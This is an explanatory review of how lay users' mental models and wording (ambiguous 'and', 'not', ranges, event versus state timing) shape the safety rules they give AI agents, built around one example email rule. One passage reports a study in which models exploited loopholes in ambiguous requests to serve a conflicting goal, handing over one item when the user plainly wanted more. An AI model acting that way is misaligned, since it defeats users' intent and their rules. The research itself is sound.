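# How lay users' mental models distort the safety rules they give to AI systems

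## Mental models, safety rules and the steps between them

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works, which they use to predict what it will do. People form mental models of thermostats, cars and calculators, and now also of AI agents. An AI agent is a program built around a large language model (software trained on huge amounts of text to continue it) that can take actions such as moving files or answering email. The person instructing an agent is often a lay user, someone without professional training in software or AI. Lay users give agents goals and safety rules, which are instructions that limit what the agent may do. Their mental models affect which dangers they think to forbid, which words seem clear enough to them, and whether they check afterwards.

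Suppose someone types this rule into an agent that manages their email, calendar and documents: "Never delete or send anything important without asking me." This rule is the example throughout.

### Where the idea of a mental model comes from

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and runs them faster than real time, so that the results can guide a decision. *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024) describes Craik's example, Kelvin's tide predictor, which was a machine of shafts and gears. It looked nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea, but it was still a useful model because it behaved like the tides.

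In *Mental models* (1983), the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird turned this into a theory of thinking and language. He argued that people understand a sentence by constructing the situation it describes, and that they reason by manipulating such constructions instead of applying rules of logic. The theory predicts particular mistakes. In one experiment that Johnson-Laird and Ragni describe, participants learned that either Jane was kneeling by the fire and watching television, or Mark was at the window peering into the garden. They then learned that Jane was kneeling by the fire. Most concluded that she was watching television. This does not follow, because the statement about Mark could be the true one, and Jane could then be kneeling by the fire without watching television. Participants had pictured each situation as a whole, but not the ways in which it could be partly false.

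*What are mental models?*, an introduction to the theory, says that people overlook possibilities as the number of alternatives grows, and that they represent what is permissible more readily than what is impermissible. If both tendencies hold for rule-writing, prohibitions are probably hard to write, because they require people to think mainly about the cases that come least easily to mind.

Researchers in human-computer interaction use the term for something more durable, a user's working knowledge of a particular system. An early National Academies report, *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, defines it as a detailed understanding of a system's parts, how they work and why. The user must also be able to "run" the model, testing an action mentally before taking it. By that standard, someone who has memorised a string of commands and knows only that it prints the file has no mental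 model of the printing system.

Most people's mental models are poor. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman watched experienced users solve arithmetic problems on several kinds of calculator and found that they pressed the CLEAR button repeatedly, whether or not the machine needed it. In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Norman interprets this as sensible, because one crude habit that works on every calculator saves them from remembering how each one differs. The same people hesitated to press CLEAR in the middle of a problem because they were unsure how much it would erase.

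Three years later Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, explained how a user can end up with the wrong model of a well-made device. The designer has one conception of the system, the Design Model, and the user forms another, the User's Model. The user cannot see the Design Model and has only the System Image, which is everything the product shows, including its controls, labels, manuals and error messages. Norman's refrigerator had one dial marked "freezer" and one marked "fresh food", which suggested two independent temperatures. In fact the dials interacted, so anyone who believed the labels would turn the wrong one. They probably interacted because the machine had a single thermostat and a single cooling unit.

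An agent's System Image consists largely of its replies. Because these are in fluent, cooperative English, a user could easily infer that the agent understands rules as a person would.

### Folk theories, trust and the problem of measurement

A folk theory is looser than a mental model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes folk theories as intuitive, informal explanations, often partial and tacit, that people use to make sense of a technology and decide how to act towards it. According to *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026), a mental model has to let its holder work out what would happen if an input changed. A folk theory can also include other beliefs, such as suspicions about the motives of the company behind the product. For example, "They never really delete anything" is a folk theory,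 while "If I put a message in the trash, the agent will treat it as gone" is part of a mental model, and the user can test it.

The word "folk" describes the explanation, not the person who holds it. Lin points out that researchers and policymakers also hold folk theories alongside their technical knowledge, so an engineer may have a folk theory of an agent without being a lay user.

Trust is a willingness to rely on the system, and a mental model is one of the things that can produce it. Popowski and colleagues note that users trust algorithms more when they can predict what the algorithms will do. But a person can also trust an agent because they wrongly believe they can predict it.

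Researchers disagree about how to find out which mental model someone holds. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a proposal for a research workshop, sort the methods in use into four families: interviews and open questions; tasks in which participants think aloud or teach the system's workings back; comprehension scales and prediction tests; and drawings and card sorts. Each family assumes something different about what a mental model is, so the results are difficult to compare, and many authors also use the term interchangeably with "folk theory". For example, an interview might establish that a user thinks the agent "knows what matters to me", while a prediction test would establish whether the same user can tell which of ten messages the agent would ask about before deleting. A good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the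 other.

*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026), a systematic review of 88 studies, found that some studies test how well people understand one specific system, while others examine lay theories about a whole class of systems. It also found that the type of system and the habits of a research community explain the choice of method better than any theory of mental models does.

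Some researchers induce a mental model in participants instead of eliciting the one they already have. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) recruited people with little understanding of AI writing assistants and gave each person one of two descriptions of such a system, with 24 people scheduled for each description. This method makes it easier to attribute differences in behaviour to differences in belief, provided participants believed what they were told, but it cannot show which beliefs they would have held without the description.

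Norman's 1983 notation shows why the difficulty will persist. If *t* is the system and *M(t)* is the user's mental model of it, a researcher reports *C(M(t))*, the researcher's own conception of that model, which Norman called "a model of a model". Any finding that users "believe" something about an agent has this form and depends on how the researcher asked.

### How a rule differs from a goal

Norman defines a goal as the state a person wishes to achieve. The person acts, looks at the result and compares it with the goal. If the goal was to clear out last year's newsletters, the user can usually tell the same afternoon whether they are gone.

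A safety rule gives the user no comparable feedback. If nothing important has come up for deletion or sending, a mailbox looks the same whether its agent has kept the example rule for six weeks or lost it on the first day. The difference shows only when a forbidden case arises, and by then the message may already have been deleted or sent. Norman observed that even a short delay makes evaluation harder, because people forget what they did and what they intended. The refrigerator took 24 hours to settle after each adjustment, while a rule about important messages may go untested for months.

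Users tend to notice a failed task sooner than a failed safety rule, but there are exceptions. An agent asked to clear out newsletters may also delete a folder of receipts, and the user may not notice for a long time. A rule can also fail visibly, when the agent applies it too broadly and asks before deleting every piece of junk mail. The user then gets annoyed and rewords the rule. If the agent applies the rule too narrowly, it asks fewer questions, which the user may like, so the mistake is less likely to be corrected.

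### Five steps from wish to protection

A user's wish has to go through five steps before it protects anyone: what the user wants, the words the user chooses, how the system interprets those words, what the software enforces, and what the user checks. Norman divided the use of a device into seven stages, all carried out by the user, from forming a goal through acting to evaluating the outcome. The five steps keep the beginning and end of that sequence and add two system steps in the middle, because an agent, unlike a refrigerator dial, interprets the user's words.

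What a user wants already depends on what they believe the system can do. Someone who does not know that the agent can accept meeting invitations or share a folder will not think of restricting either action, and so will not write even a badly worded rule about it.

How users word a safety rule depends on what they think the AI is like. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared how people specify long pieces of work for human colleagues and for AI. People gave humans open-ended instructions and AI rigid, prescriptive ones, a difference the paper traced to assumptions about the AI's reasoning, agency, knowledge and capacity. Neither style is obviously safe. *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* (Saßmannshausen and Wagener, 2026) argues that mental models inherited from predictable machines and from human teamwork both misdescribe generative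 AI. A user who imagines a machine may list five folders and forget the sixth, while one who imagines a colleague may write "important" and leave the rest to common sense.

A worded rule can have several definite meanings, or readings, and its author can wrongly assume that the system will pick the one they had in mind. Popowski and colleagues tested a related kind of prediction. They showed 1,250 people political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, then asked which of two new posts the same algorithm would rank higher. People predicted well when the algorithm followed a concept they recognised, the concept was a single idea, and the algorithm applied it as they would. If any of these conditions failed, accuracy fell to near chance, even for algorithms as simple as a word count. "Important" is familiar and feels like a single idea, but users cannot see whether an agent applies it as they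 would. The experiment concerned social media feeds, so it is only an analogy and does not estimate how often agents misjudge importance.

Enforcing a rule is separate from understanding it. Software outside the model can enforce a limit, as when a mail account refuses to send without a click from its owner. A rule typed into a conversation has no such enforcement, though a user may suppose that it does. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a user who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, which tells the version-control program Git which files to leave out of its records. The agent may read those files anyway and pass private data to an outside company. Beliefs about memory also matter at this step. Lin identifies two opposite misconceptions, that language models remember everything about their users and that they remember nothing. What a product keeps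 depends on whether the information is in the model's fixed weights, the text of the current conversation or a separate store.

The last step is the check, where users with a wrong mental model can misinterpret what they accurately observe. In a study of automated heating that Bremer describes in *When mental models grow (c)old*, the system warmed a room ahead of schedule so that it would be comfortable when the occupants arrived. Nine of the fourteen participants noticed the heating, mistook it for a fault and tried to lower the temperature. Users can also make the opposite error and assume that a quiet agent is obedient, without observing what it does.

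### What the example rule leaves open

"Never delete or send anything important without asking me" is a standing rule, one set in advance to govern all later actions of a kind. Such rules come down to "allow", "ask" or "never". This one opens with "never" but amounts to "ask", and it may imply "allow" for everything unimportant. Its wording leaves at least these questions to whoever or whatever applies it:

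- What makes an item important, who decides, and when? A parking receipt may matter only once the fine arrives.
- Does deleting include moving a message to the trash, archiving it, or overwriting an older version of a document?
- Does sending mean email only, or also calendar invitations, shared links and web forms?
- Does "important" limit both verbs? The user may have wanted a question before the agent sends anything whatever.
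- Must the agent ask about each item, or can it ask about forty at once? Does a yes today cover a similar case tomorrow, and what should happen if no answer comes?
- Is "me" only the account's owner, or also a partner or an assistant who uses the same agent?
- Does the rule outlast the conversation, and does a later "clean up my inbox" suspend it?
- Does it concern the moment of deletion, or a condition that lasts as long as the item matters?

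Even if only six of these were open, with two possible answers each, the sentence would have 2⁶ = 64 readings. Many are far-fetched, but a user who pictured one situation while typing has probably considered very few of the others.

### Evidence from older systems

Few studies observe lay users giving safety rules to language-model agents, so much of the relevant evidence comes from robots and smart homes. Ordinary people have long set standing rules in smart homes, often as trigger-action rules of the form "if this happens, do that". Bremer recounts that in 1986 Willett Kempton found people who held a "valve theory" of the thermostat. They thought the dial regulated how strongly the heat flowed, and one compared it to a gas pedal. But a thermostat on an ordinary radiator or forced-air system switches the heating on or off according to the room's temperature. Such beliefs persist when the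 technology changes. When the automated system in the fourteen-person study turned the heating off because the energy network was under strain, seven participants wanted to override it by raising the temperature, changing the schedule or switching the automation off.

Robots add physical danger, and people often instruct them by speech. Cars that partly drive themselves are a similar case. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) contrasts folk theories about recommendation feeds, where little is at stake, with drivers' theories about vehicles, where a wrong theory can endanger lives. Drivers, like users of agents, also have to revise their theories when a software update changes how the system behaves.

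These findings are hard to carry over to AI agents mainly because older systems ran rules literally. A home controller set to turn off the heating when the last phone leaves the house will do so even if a guest without a phone is still in the living room. Because it does this every time, the owner can discover the fault by experiment and fix the rule. An agent interprets the rule, so it might infer that the guest is there and leave the heating on, or it might misread a rule that a literal system would have carried out correctly. It may also respond differently to the same situation each time, because a language model produces probabilities over possible continuations, as Lin explains, and a separate procedure picks one. The same model can also behave quite differently in two products that give it different tools and instructions.

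So the failure rates of trigger-action rules are a poor guide to those of agents. Findings about people, such as which cases they forget to mention, should transfer better, although even these may change because people word a rule for the kind of machine they think they have. Forming a correct picture of that machine is also harder than it was. A heating controller has only a handful of functions to learn, while an agent with access to a mailbox, a calendar and the web has no such short list. Norman thought a coherent conceptual model was easiest to design for a specialised tool such as a spreadsheet, and "perhaps undoable" for a general-purpose system with an unlimited range of users and powers.

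## How non-programmers word rules and exceptions

Non-programmers phrase rules in ways that another person usually understands but that a system that takes the wording literally often gets wrong. Much of the evidence comes from *Studying the Language and Structure in Non-Programmers' Solutions to Programming Problems* (2001), in which John Pane, Chotirat Ratanamahatana and Brad Myers asked people who had never programmed to write instructions for a computer in whatever way came naturally. The instructions concerned a video game and tables of data, not safety, but they relied on the same small words that prohibitions do, such as "and", "not", "but" and "above".

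### What people write when nobody shows them how

The researchers had to ask their questions without suggesting how to word the answers. If they had asked how to make the monsters turn blue when PacMan eats a power pill, participants could have copied the rule from the question. The team therefore used pictures, short animations and very little text, according to *More Natural Programming Languages and Environments*, Pane and Myers's 2006 overview of the project. Participants answered on paper, in words or drawings, and independent analysts classified the sentences by structure and by how they used particular words.

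In study one, twelve children with no programming experience described nine scenes from PacMan. The analysts classified 54% of their statements as event rules, such as "when pacman loses all his lives, its game over". Only 18% were constraints, which state something that must always hold, for example that PacMan cannot pass through walls. Most safety rules are constraints, which the children used about a third as often as event rules. An event rule covers only the events its author thought of. "When a client asks for a file, check with me" doesn't cover a file that the agent attaches unasked, but "no file leaves without my approval" does. However, PacMan consists almost entirely of events, and a different topic might have drawn out more constraints.

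The children also had to describe situations in which the outcome depended on several conditions. In 27% of these descriptions, they stated a general case and then added exceptions.

In study two, 19 non-programmers (5 adults and 14 children) described operations on tables of data, in tasks closer to office work. Their use of "and" in Boolean expressions, which combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not", was wrong 76% of the time by the rules of programming languages. "But" meant "except" in 92% of its uses. Half of the number ranges they described had gaps or overlaps.

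These percentages are less reliable than they look. The two studies had 31 participants between them, 26 of them children, and the percentages are shares of word uses, not of people. Pane and Myers report that participants rarely wrote Boolean expressions, so a few people with a fixed habit could have produced much of the 76%. "Not" as an operator occurred 0.1 times per participant, or once or twice in a group of either size. The studies are good evidence that these patterns exist, but not of how often an adult with an email agent would produce them.

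Participants who wrote "and" where a programmer would write "or" had often written good English that a human assistant would have understood correctly. The problem was a mismatch between the wording and its reader, so a more accurate picture of the reader should help. Pane and Myers cite a 1985 experiment in which Galotti and Ganong got more precise instructions from non-programmers by making sure they understood how limited the recipient's intelligence was. Pane and Myers applied the same idea to HANDS, a programming system for children. They drew the character that carries out the program as an animal, like a dog that knows a few commands, so that users wouldn't overestimate how much it understood.

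### How small words change a safety rule

Suppose a user writes, "Ask me before deleting email from my bank and my landlord." The user means email from either sender, which Boolean logic expresses with "or". In Boolean logic, "and" selects only items that meet both conditions, and no email comes from both senders. A filter that applied the rule literally would therefore protect nothing, and it would run without an error message.

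Pane and Myers tested whether people do better without these words. They showed children and adults a grid of nine coloured shapes, some marked, and asked for a query to select the marked ones. Participants did this once in text and once with "match forms". In a match form, conditions listed in the same column must all hold, and a second column gives an alternative, so nobody has to write "and" or "or". People wrote significantly better queries with the forms. When they interpreted finished queries, they did about equally well with either format.

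"Not" causes trouble because it is often unclear how much of the sentence it governs. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026), a work on turning formal mathematics into readable prose, gives the example "it is not the case that n is odd and n is prime". This can deny the combination, ¬(A ∧ B), or deny only the first part and assert the second, (¬A) ∧ B. The rule "Don't delete files that are not backed up and shared" has the same ambiguity. If "not" governs the whole phrase "backed up and shared", the rule protects every file that has no backup or isn't shared, including a private file with no backup. If "not" governs only "backed up", the rule protects only shared files with no backup, and the agent may delete the private file, which is probably the one its owner most needs to keep.

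Exceptions usually arrive after the rule, sometimes in the same sentence and sometimes a week later. "Ask me before deleting files, but not the ones in Downloads" fits the pattern in which "but" means "except". However, it does not settle what the exception is an exception to. The agent may be free to delete the files in Downloads without asking, or it may have to leave them alone altogether. An exception in a separate message is harder still. A user who writes "Never send documents to clients" on Monday and "Invoices are fine" on Thursday has most likely exempted invoices from Monday's rule, yet a system that treats each sentence as complete in itself could take Monday's "never" as still covering them. (Which rule should win when two conflict is a separate problem, as is the moment at which each begins to apply.)

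In rules about ranges, the mistake occurs at the boundary. "Ask me about payments above $100, and just make the ones below $100" doesn't cover a payment of exactly $100. "Payments up to $100 are fine, but ask me from $100" gives conflicting instructions for that amount. Boundaries and prices both tend to be round numbers, so payments that fall exactly on a boundary are not rare. One participant in the Pane studies wrote "Move everyone below the 5th place down by one." If a newcomer takes fifth place, the current holder has to move down too, but a strict reading of "below" leaves that person where they are.

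When a rule uses a plural, it can be unclear whether a limit applies to each item or to all of them together. "Don't make payments above $100 without asking" may allow four payments of $40 to the same shop in one afternoon, or it may stop the agent at the third, when the total reaches $120. Non-programmers are especially likely to write such rules. Pane and Myers found that participants acted on whole groups at once ("all of the blue monsters") much more often than they went through the members one at a time. In agent systems, the ambiguity can arise even when the user names a single item. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a task with a limit of one purchase, which the system divides among several agents. If each agent gets its own allowance of one, the system can buy two. The paper describes a shared reservation as the remedy, so that one agent's purchase uses up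 the allowance for all of them.

### Four readings of the example rule

"Never delete or send anything important without asking me" contains two of these ambiguities at once. "Important" may limit both verbs or only "send", in which case the agent must ask before every deletion. And an approval may cover one item or a whole batch. Combining the two gives four readings:

1. Ask about each important item separately, before deleting or sending it.
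2. Ask before deleting or sending important items, but one approval can cover a batch.
3. Ask about every item separately before deleting it, whether or not it is important, and about each important item before sending it.
4. Ask before any deletion and before sending important items, but one approval can cover a batch.

Logical notation makes the difference exact. For any item x, let D(x) mean that the agent deletes it, S(x) that the agent sends it, I(x) that it is important, and A(x) that the user has approved that particular item. Reading 1 is then

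(D(x) ∨ S(x)) ∧ I(x) → A(x)

and reading 3 is

(D(x) → A(x)) ∧ ((S(x) ∧ I(x)) → A(x)).

Readings 2 and 4 have the same form as 1 and 3, except that A(x) means "x belongs to a batch that the user has approved".

Two ordinary jobs are enough to distinguish all four readings. In one, the agent is about to delete forty unimportant old newsletters, and in the other, three important signed contracts.

| Reading | Forty newsletters | Three contracts |
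|---|---|---|
| 1. Both verbs, item by item | No question | Three questions |
| 2. Both verbs, by batch | No question | One question |
| 3. Every deletion, item by item | Forty questions | Three questions |
| 4. Every deletion, by batch | One question | One question |

A user who watched the agent clear out the newsletters without asking could rule out readings 3 and 4, but could not tell reading 1 from reading 2 until the agent reached the contracts.

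Reading 3 is the strictest. An agent that obeys it also obeys the other three, provided a single item counts as a batch of one. Reading 2 is the loosest. An agent in doubt could always follow reading 3 and comply with whichever reading the user meant, but it would have to ask forty questions about newsletters, and few people would tolerate that for long.

Someone also has to decide what a batch contains. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that several actions may carry out one decision the user has already approved, and argues that a new action needs no new approval if it stays within that decision's scope. This is sensible for the three contracts if the user saw all three before saying yes. But if the agent asked only "Delete the old contracts?" and finds a fourth an hour later, whether the approval covers it depends on what the user took "the old contracts" to mean.

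A user can remove both ambiguities with plain sentences: "Ask me before you delete anything. Ask me before you send anything important. Ask about each item separately." This wording allows only reading 3, but it still leaves "important" undefined, and rearranging the sentence would not define it.

### Prohibitions in working software

File permissions are an older case of people telling a computer what others must not do. In *Improving User-Interface Dependability Through Mitigation of Human Error*, Roy Maxion and Robert Reeder (2005) studied people setting them in Windows XP, where a person's access to a file depended on the entries for that person and for every group the person belonged to. Someone who wanted to stop a colleague from changing a file might leave the colleague's "write" box empty and assume that was enough. But an empty box didn't forbid anything, so a group entry could still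 let the colleague write. To forbid the change, the user had to enter an explicit "deny", which overrode the group's permission.

Maxion and Reeder built an alternative interface, Salmon, that showed the permissions a person would end up with, and it raised accuracy as much as fourfold. Participants did not have to word rules in English, so ambiguous language cannot explain their mistakes. They went wrong because they could not see how the permission they entered combined with the others. Users are in a similar position when they type a prohibition into an agent that already has a company policy, a set of default permissions and last month's instructions.

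Software can now translate written access rules into formal ones. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which a language model fills in a small fixed template, and a compiler that uses no language model builds the formal policy from it. The paper warns against checking only whether the result is well formed. If a sentence lets someone see a patient's medical identifier but the formal rule opens the whole record, the rule can still pass every structural check. The paper therefore also measures faithfulness, which is whether the extracted rules match the meaning of the sentence. This catches translation errors, but if a user puts "and" in the wrong place, a faithful translation can produce a rule the user never wanted. Formal standing rules also do not necessarily make people safer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies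 Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared user-written "allow", "ask" and "never" rules with two other permission designs and did not find that the user-written rules gave stronger control.

*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) is the best direct comparison of ways to express a prohibition, in this case on unwanted comments. The 37 participants had no programming experience, and each was asked to imagine being a YouTube creator whose videos on gun control had gone viral. They first marked 100 comments "keep" or "remove" to record what they wanted, then had 15 minutes with each of three tools. One learned from further examples that they labelled, another ran keyword rules joined by "and" with optional exceptions, and the third passed a plain-English description to a version of GPT-4.

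Recall is the share of unwanted comments that a filter removes, and precision is the share of removed comments that were unwanted. Recall for plain-English prompts was 23 percentage points higher than for keyword rules and about 20 points higher than for labelled examples. Precision was about the same for prompts and keyword rules. For the example rule, recall would be the share of important items that the agent asks about, and precision the share of its questions that concern something important. Missing an important item usually does more harm than asking an unnecessary question, so the comparison suggests that plain language is better than a list of keywords for a first attempt at a safety rule.

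Improving that first attempt was much harder. Participants using prompts reached 95% of their best overall score within five minutes on average, and their precision then levelled off. They tended to add new categories of unwanted comments instead of narrowing the ones they had, because narrowing took more thought. One participant could not get the model to distinguish mild insults from serious attacks. Another pasted in a comment as an example of what to remove, but the filter still kept it.

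The keyword tool had a subtler version of the problem with "and". A participant who wanted to remove personal attacks against an organisation made a list of attacking phrases and a list of organisations, and required a comment to match both. But a comment that insults a neighbour and praises a charity also matches both lists. The participant needed to specify that the attack was aimed at the organisation, which "and" cannot do.

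Some participants gave up on describing what they meant and wrote prompts that resembled keyword rules, such as "remove texts that call people stupid, dumb or idiots". They hoped the model would catch spelling variants without generalising any further. The tool showed participants which comments each prompt removed. Someone who writes a safety rule for an agent normally gets no such display, so people probably refine safety rules less well than the levelling-off that Wang and colleagues observed would suggest. The GPT-4 model dates from 2023, though, and a current model might have separated the insults from the attacks.

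### How current models handle the same wording

A capable language model corrects many of the mistakes that defeated older systems. A current agent is very unlikely to conclude that "email from my bank and my landlord" refers to messages with two senders, because that reading is absurd. Common sense helps less when both readings are reasonable. "Ask me before deleting email from clients and about invoices" could cover all client email plus everything about invoices, or only client email about invoices, and a sensible person might mean either. Better models should therefore reduce the problem to cases that knowledge of the world can't settle, such as the four readings of the example rule.

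Published tests mostly examine narrower abilities, such as handling "not", and models do worse on this than a user would guess. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer only 48% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 60%. Otherwise they repeated the original answer, which is like answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" The open models in the study repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that negation shifts the probabilities of the answers in the right direction, but often not far enough to change the most likely answer.

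Models' answers to questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" may not show how they handle prohibitions. People rarely ask such questions, and a model might reasonably suspect a typing error. Instructions like "Don't delete the contracts" are far more common, and their meaning depends on the negation. The same caution applies to *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), which asked models whether they agreed with statements such as "They should NOT rob the store." Open-source models disagreed 80% of the time, in effect endorsing the robbery, while commercial models did so far less often. A related audit, *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), acknowledges that its own statements of this kind ask for an opinion about somebody else's dilemma rather than give the model an instruction.

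In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, 100 short writing tasks with a required word count, and changed only the wording of that requirement. The models met it 49.5% of the time when told "Answer using exactly N words", 40.8% with "Never use more or fewer than N words", and 28.9% with "Avoid using any number of words other than N". People who read the instructions agreed on what they required, so the wording changed the models' compliance without changing the meaning.

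Another part of the experiment is evidence against advising users to phrase every rule positively. In a panel of nine models, a positive sentence that mentioned the number late ("The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N") lowered compliance from 54.9% to 36.7%, close to the 33.8% for the "avoid" version. The double negative "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" did as well as the plain positive form. These figures cannot be used to predict how often an agent would break the example rule, because deciding whether to ask before a deletion doesn't require counting words, and because the researchers had switched off GPT-5.5's reasoning. But they do undermine the assumption that two wordings with the same meaning give the same protection.

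The closest evidence on the choice between each item and the whole batch concerns formatting. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) report in *ScopeIF* that models handle simple limits on a whole reply well but still struggle with limits on its parts, such as a requirement that applies to every sentence. If models have the same difficulty with actions, an agent that correctly chose reading 1 could still skip the question for the second of three contracts.

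When an instruction has two reasonable readings, the user may never find out. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) observes that models often answer according to one interpretation without mentioning the others. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) finds that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked directly whether it is ambiguous, but rarely point out the ambiguity in their ordinary answers.

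Even a model that recognises the intended reading may not act on it. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gave models a goal that conflicted with an ambiguous request. In one scenario the model had to keep as many gold rings as it could, and a user asked for "some" of them. Llama 3.1 70B handed over a single item in 318 of 480 trials of this type, although it correctly identified, when asked, that the user wanted more than one. Other models did the same with rules of the form "A and B or C", choosing the grouping that better served their goal. Many models in the study did not behave this way with "some", all of them are now old, and the researchers deliberately wrote the conflict into the instructions. But users create milder conflicts of the same kind without noticing. Someone who has set the example rule and then tells the agent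 to empty the inbox by noon has given it a task that it can finish faster by counting fewer messages as important.

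## When a rule applies and how rules interact

A rule can be clearly worded and still leave open when it applies. "Lock the front door at night" could mean locking the door once, at nightfall, or keeping it locked until morning. If someone goes out at eleven and leaves the door unlocked, only a system that follows the second interpretation will lock it again. People who write rules for smart homes often confuse these two kinds of instruction. They also have trouble predicting what several rules will do together.

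### Events, states and kinds of action

In *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming*, Huang and Cakmak (2015) argued that earlier work on trigger-action systems had neglected two related distinctions. The first is between events, which happen at a moment (a door opens), and states, which last (a door is open). The second is between three kinds of action. Instantaneous actions, such as sending an email, are over at once; extended actions, such as brewing coffee, take a while and then finish; and sustained actions, such as turning on a light, produce a state that continues until something ends it. In two user studies, they found that people interpreted trigger-action programs inconsistently and made errors when writing programs to produce a desired behaviour.

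*Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming* (McCall, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical case. Bob has one rule that locks his door at 7 p.m. and another that unlocks it when he arrives home. When he comes home at eight, he may assume that the first rule will lock the door behind him. But that rule is triggered by an event, the clock reaching 7 p.m., which has already passed, so the door stays unlocked. Bob is treating the trigger as a state that lasts all evening and keeps the door locked.

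An email agent performs all three kinds of action. Sending a message is instantaneous, clearing out a large folder is extended, and sharing a folder is sustained. The rule "Never delete or send anything important without asking me" works best for instantaneous actions, because the agent can ask once, just before it sends the message. But a user might approve sharing a folder of holiday photographs with a cousin, then save a passport scan there three months later. The cousin can now open the scan, although the agent has sent nothing since it asked. Extended actions cause a similar problem, because an important message can arrive during a clean-up that the user approved before the message existed.

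### Words for moments and words for durations

Huang and Cakmak recommended using different conjunctions for events and states, such as "when" for events and "while" for states. Zancanaro, Gallitto and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Improving Mental Models in IoT End-User Development* with 30 Italian students who had never programmed. Each student read six smart-home scenarios, each with one or two rules, and predicted what the rules would do. Half the scenarios used "if" for both events and states, and the other half used "when" for events and "while" for states. Students answered 79% of the questions correctly with "when" and "while", against 64% with "if". Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both formats, so they did not notice that they were making more mistakes with "if".

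After reading a tutorial, all of these students could say what an event was, and all but two could say what a state was. The researchers had also printed events and states in different colours. The students still found it hard to work out how an event and a state combine in a rule.

In *Language and Temporal Aspects*, Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2023) asked eleven Italian non-programmers to complete rules for 24 scenarios in their own words while thinking aloud. Half the scenarios called for a response to an event (close the window when rain starts, to keep water out) and half for a response to a state (keep an umbrella open in the rain). Participants associated "as soon as" with a moment and "while" with a duration. "As long as" also suggested a duration, but drew attention to its end. "If" and "when" could mean either. One participant took "when" to mean "as soon as" in one scenario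 and a duration in another. Another participant noticed that the wording could change a safety rule about headlights. With "when the car starts to move", a driver could switch them off again after setting off, but with "is moving", the driver would have to keep them on.

The two studies seem to conflict on "when", which helped Zancanaro's students but confused Andrao's participants. The most likely explanation is that Zancanaro and colleagues used "when" alongside "while", and the contrast helped readers see that "when" marked the momentary part. Both studies had small samples and were in Italian, but Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2025), in *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, again describe confusing events with states as a frequent mistake among non-programmers. For users, "While I'm on holiday, don't send anything" is safer than "When I go on holiday, don't send anything",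 which might cover only the day of departure.

Andrao and colleagues also found that in many everyday scenarios, participants preferred to put the condition first because it comes first in time. But in safety scenarios about fire, traffic or household accidents, almost all of them put the action first, as in "keep the headlights on while the car is moving", because the action seemed most important. Earlier research they cite found that sentences about simultaneous events are easier to understand when they begin with "while". So the order people prefer for safety rules may make the timing easier to overlook.

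### "Always" as a logical operator

Linear temporal logic is a formal language for describing how a system behaves over time. It treats a system's history as a sequence of moments. The operator G, for "globally", means "always", so G(p) is true if p is true at every moment. F(p) means that p is true now or at some later moment, so "never p" is ¬F(p), or equivalently G(¬p). X(p) means that p is true at the next moment.

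Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AutoTap*, asked smart-home users what should always or never be true of their homes. One answered that the window should never be opened while the air conditioning is on. Let C mean that the air conditioning is on, W that the window is open, and o that the window has just opened. The sentence then has an event reading and a state reading:

Event reading: ¬F(C ∧ X(o))

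State reading: ¬F(C ∧ W), or equivalently G(C → ¬W)

Under the event reading, nobody may open the window while the air conditioning is running. Under the state reading, the window may not be open at any moment while the air conditioning is running, however it came to be open. The two give different results on an afternoon that begins with the window already open:

| Step | Breaks the event reading? | Breaks the state reading? |
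|---|---|---|
| 1. The window is open and the air conditioning is off | No | No |
| 2. The air conditioning switches on | No | Yes |
| 3. Someone closes the window | No | No |
| 4. Someone opens it again | Yes | Yes |

The state reading is stricter. If only one thing changes at a time, opening the window while the air conditioning is on leaves the window open and the cooling on, which the state reading also forbids. Step 2 violates only the state reading. Someone who wants to save electricity surely means the state reading, but the words "be opened" fit the event reading better.

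A single trigger-action rule can't guarantee the state reading, because either device can cause the violation. AutoTap, a system that turns limits into trigger-action rules, generates two rules for a window that must never be open in the rain. One closes the window if rain starts while it is open, and the other closes it if it opens while rain is falling. The air conditioning limit needs a similar pair, but there the system could either close the window or switch off the cooling, and the limit doesn't specify which. AutoTap avoids actions that undo the event that triggered the rule, so if a person opened the window, it would favor switching off the air conditioning, though the user might have wanted the window closed instead.

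AutoTap's rules also respond only after the forbidden combination has begun. The system treats a violation as acceptable if its own rule ends it immediately. This works for a window, which can close again a second later, but an agent can't reliably unsend an email. The agent therefore has to ask before it takes an irreversible action.

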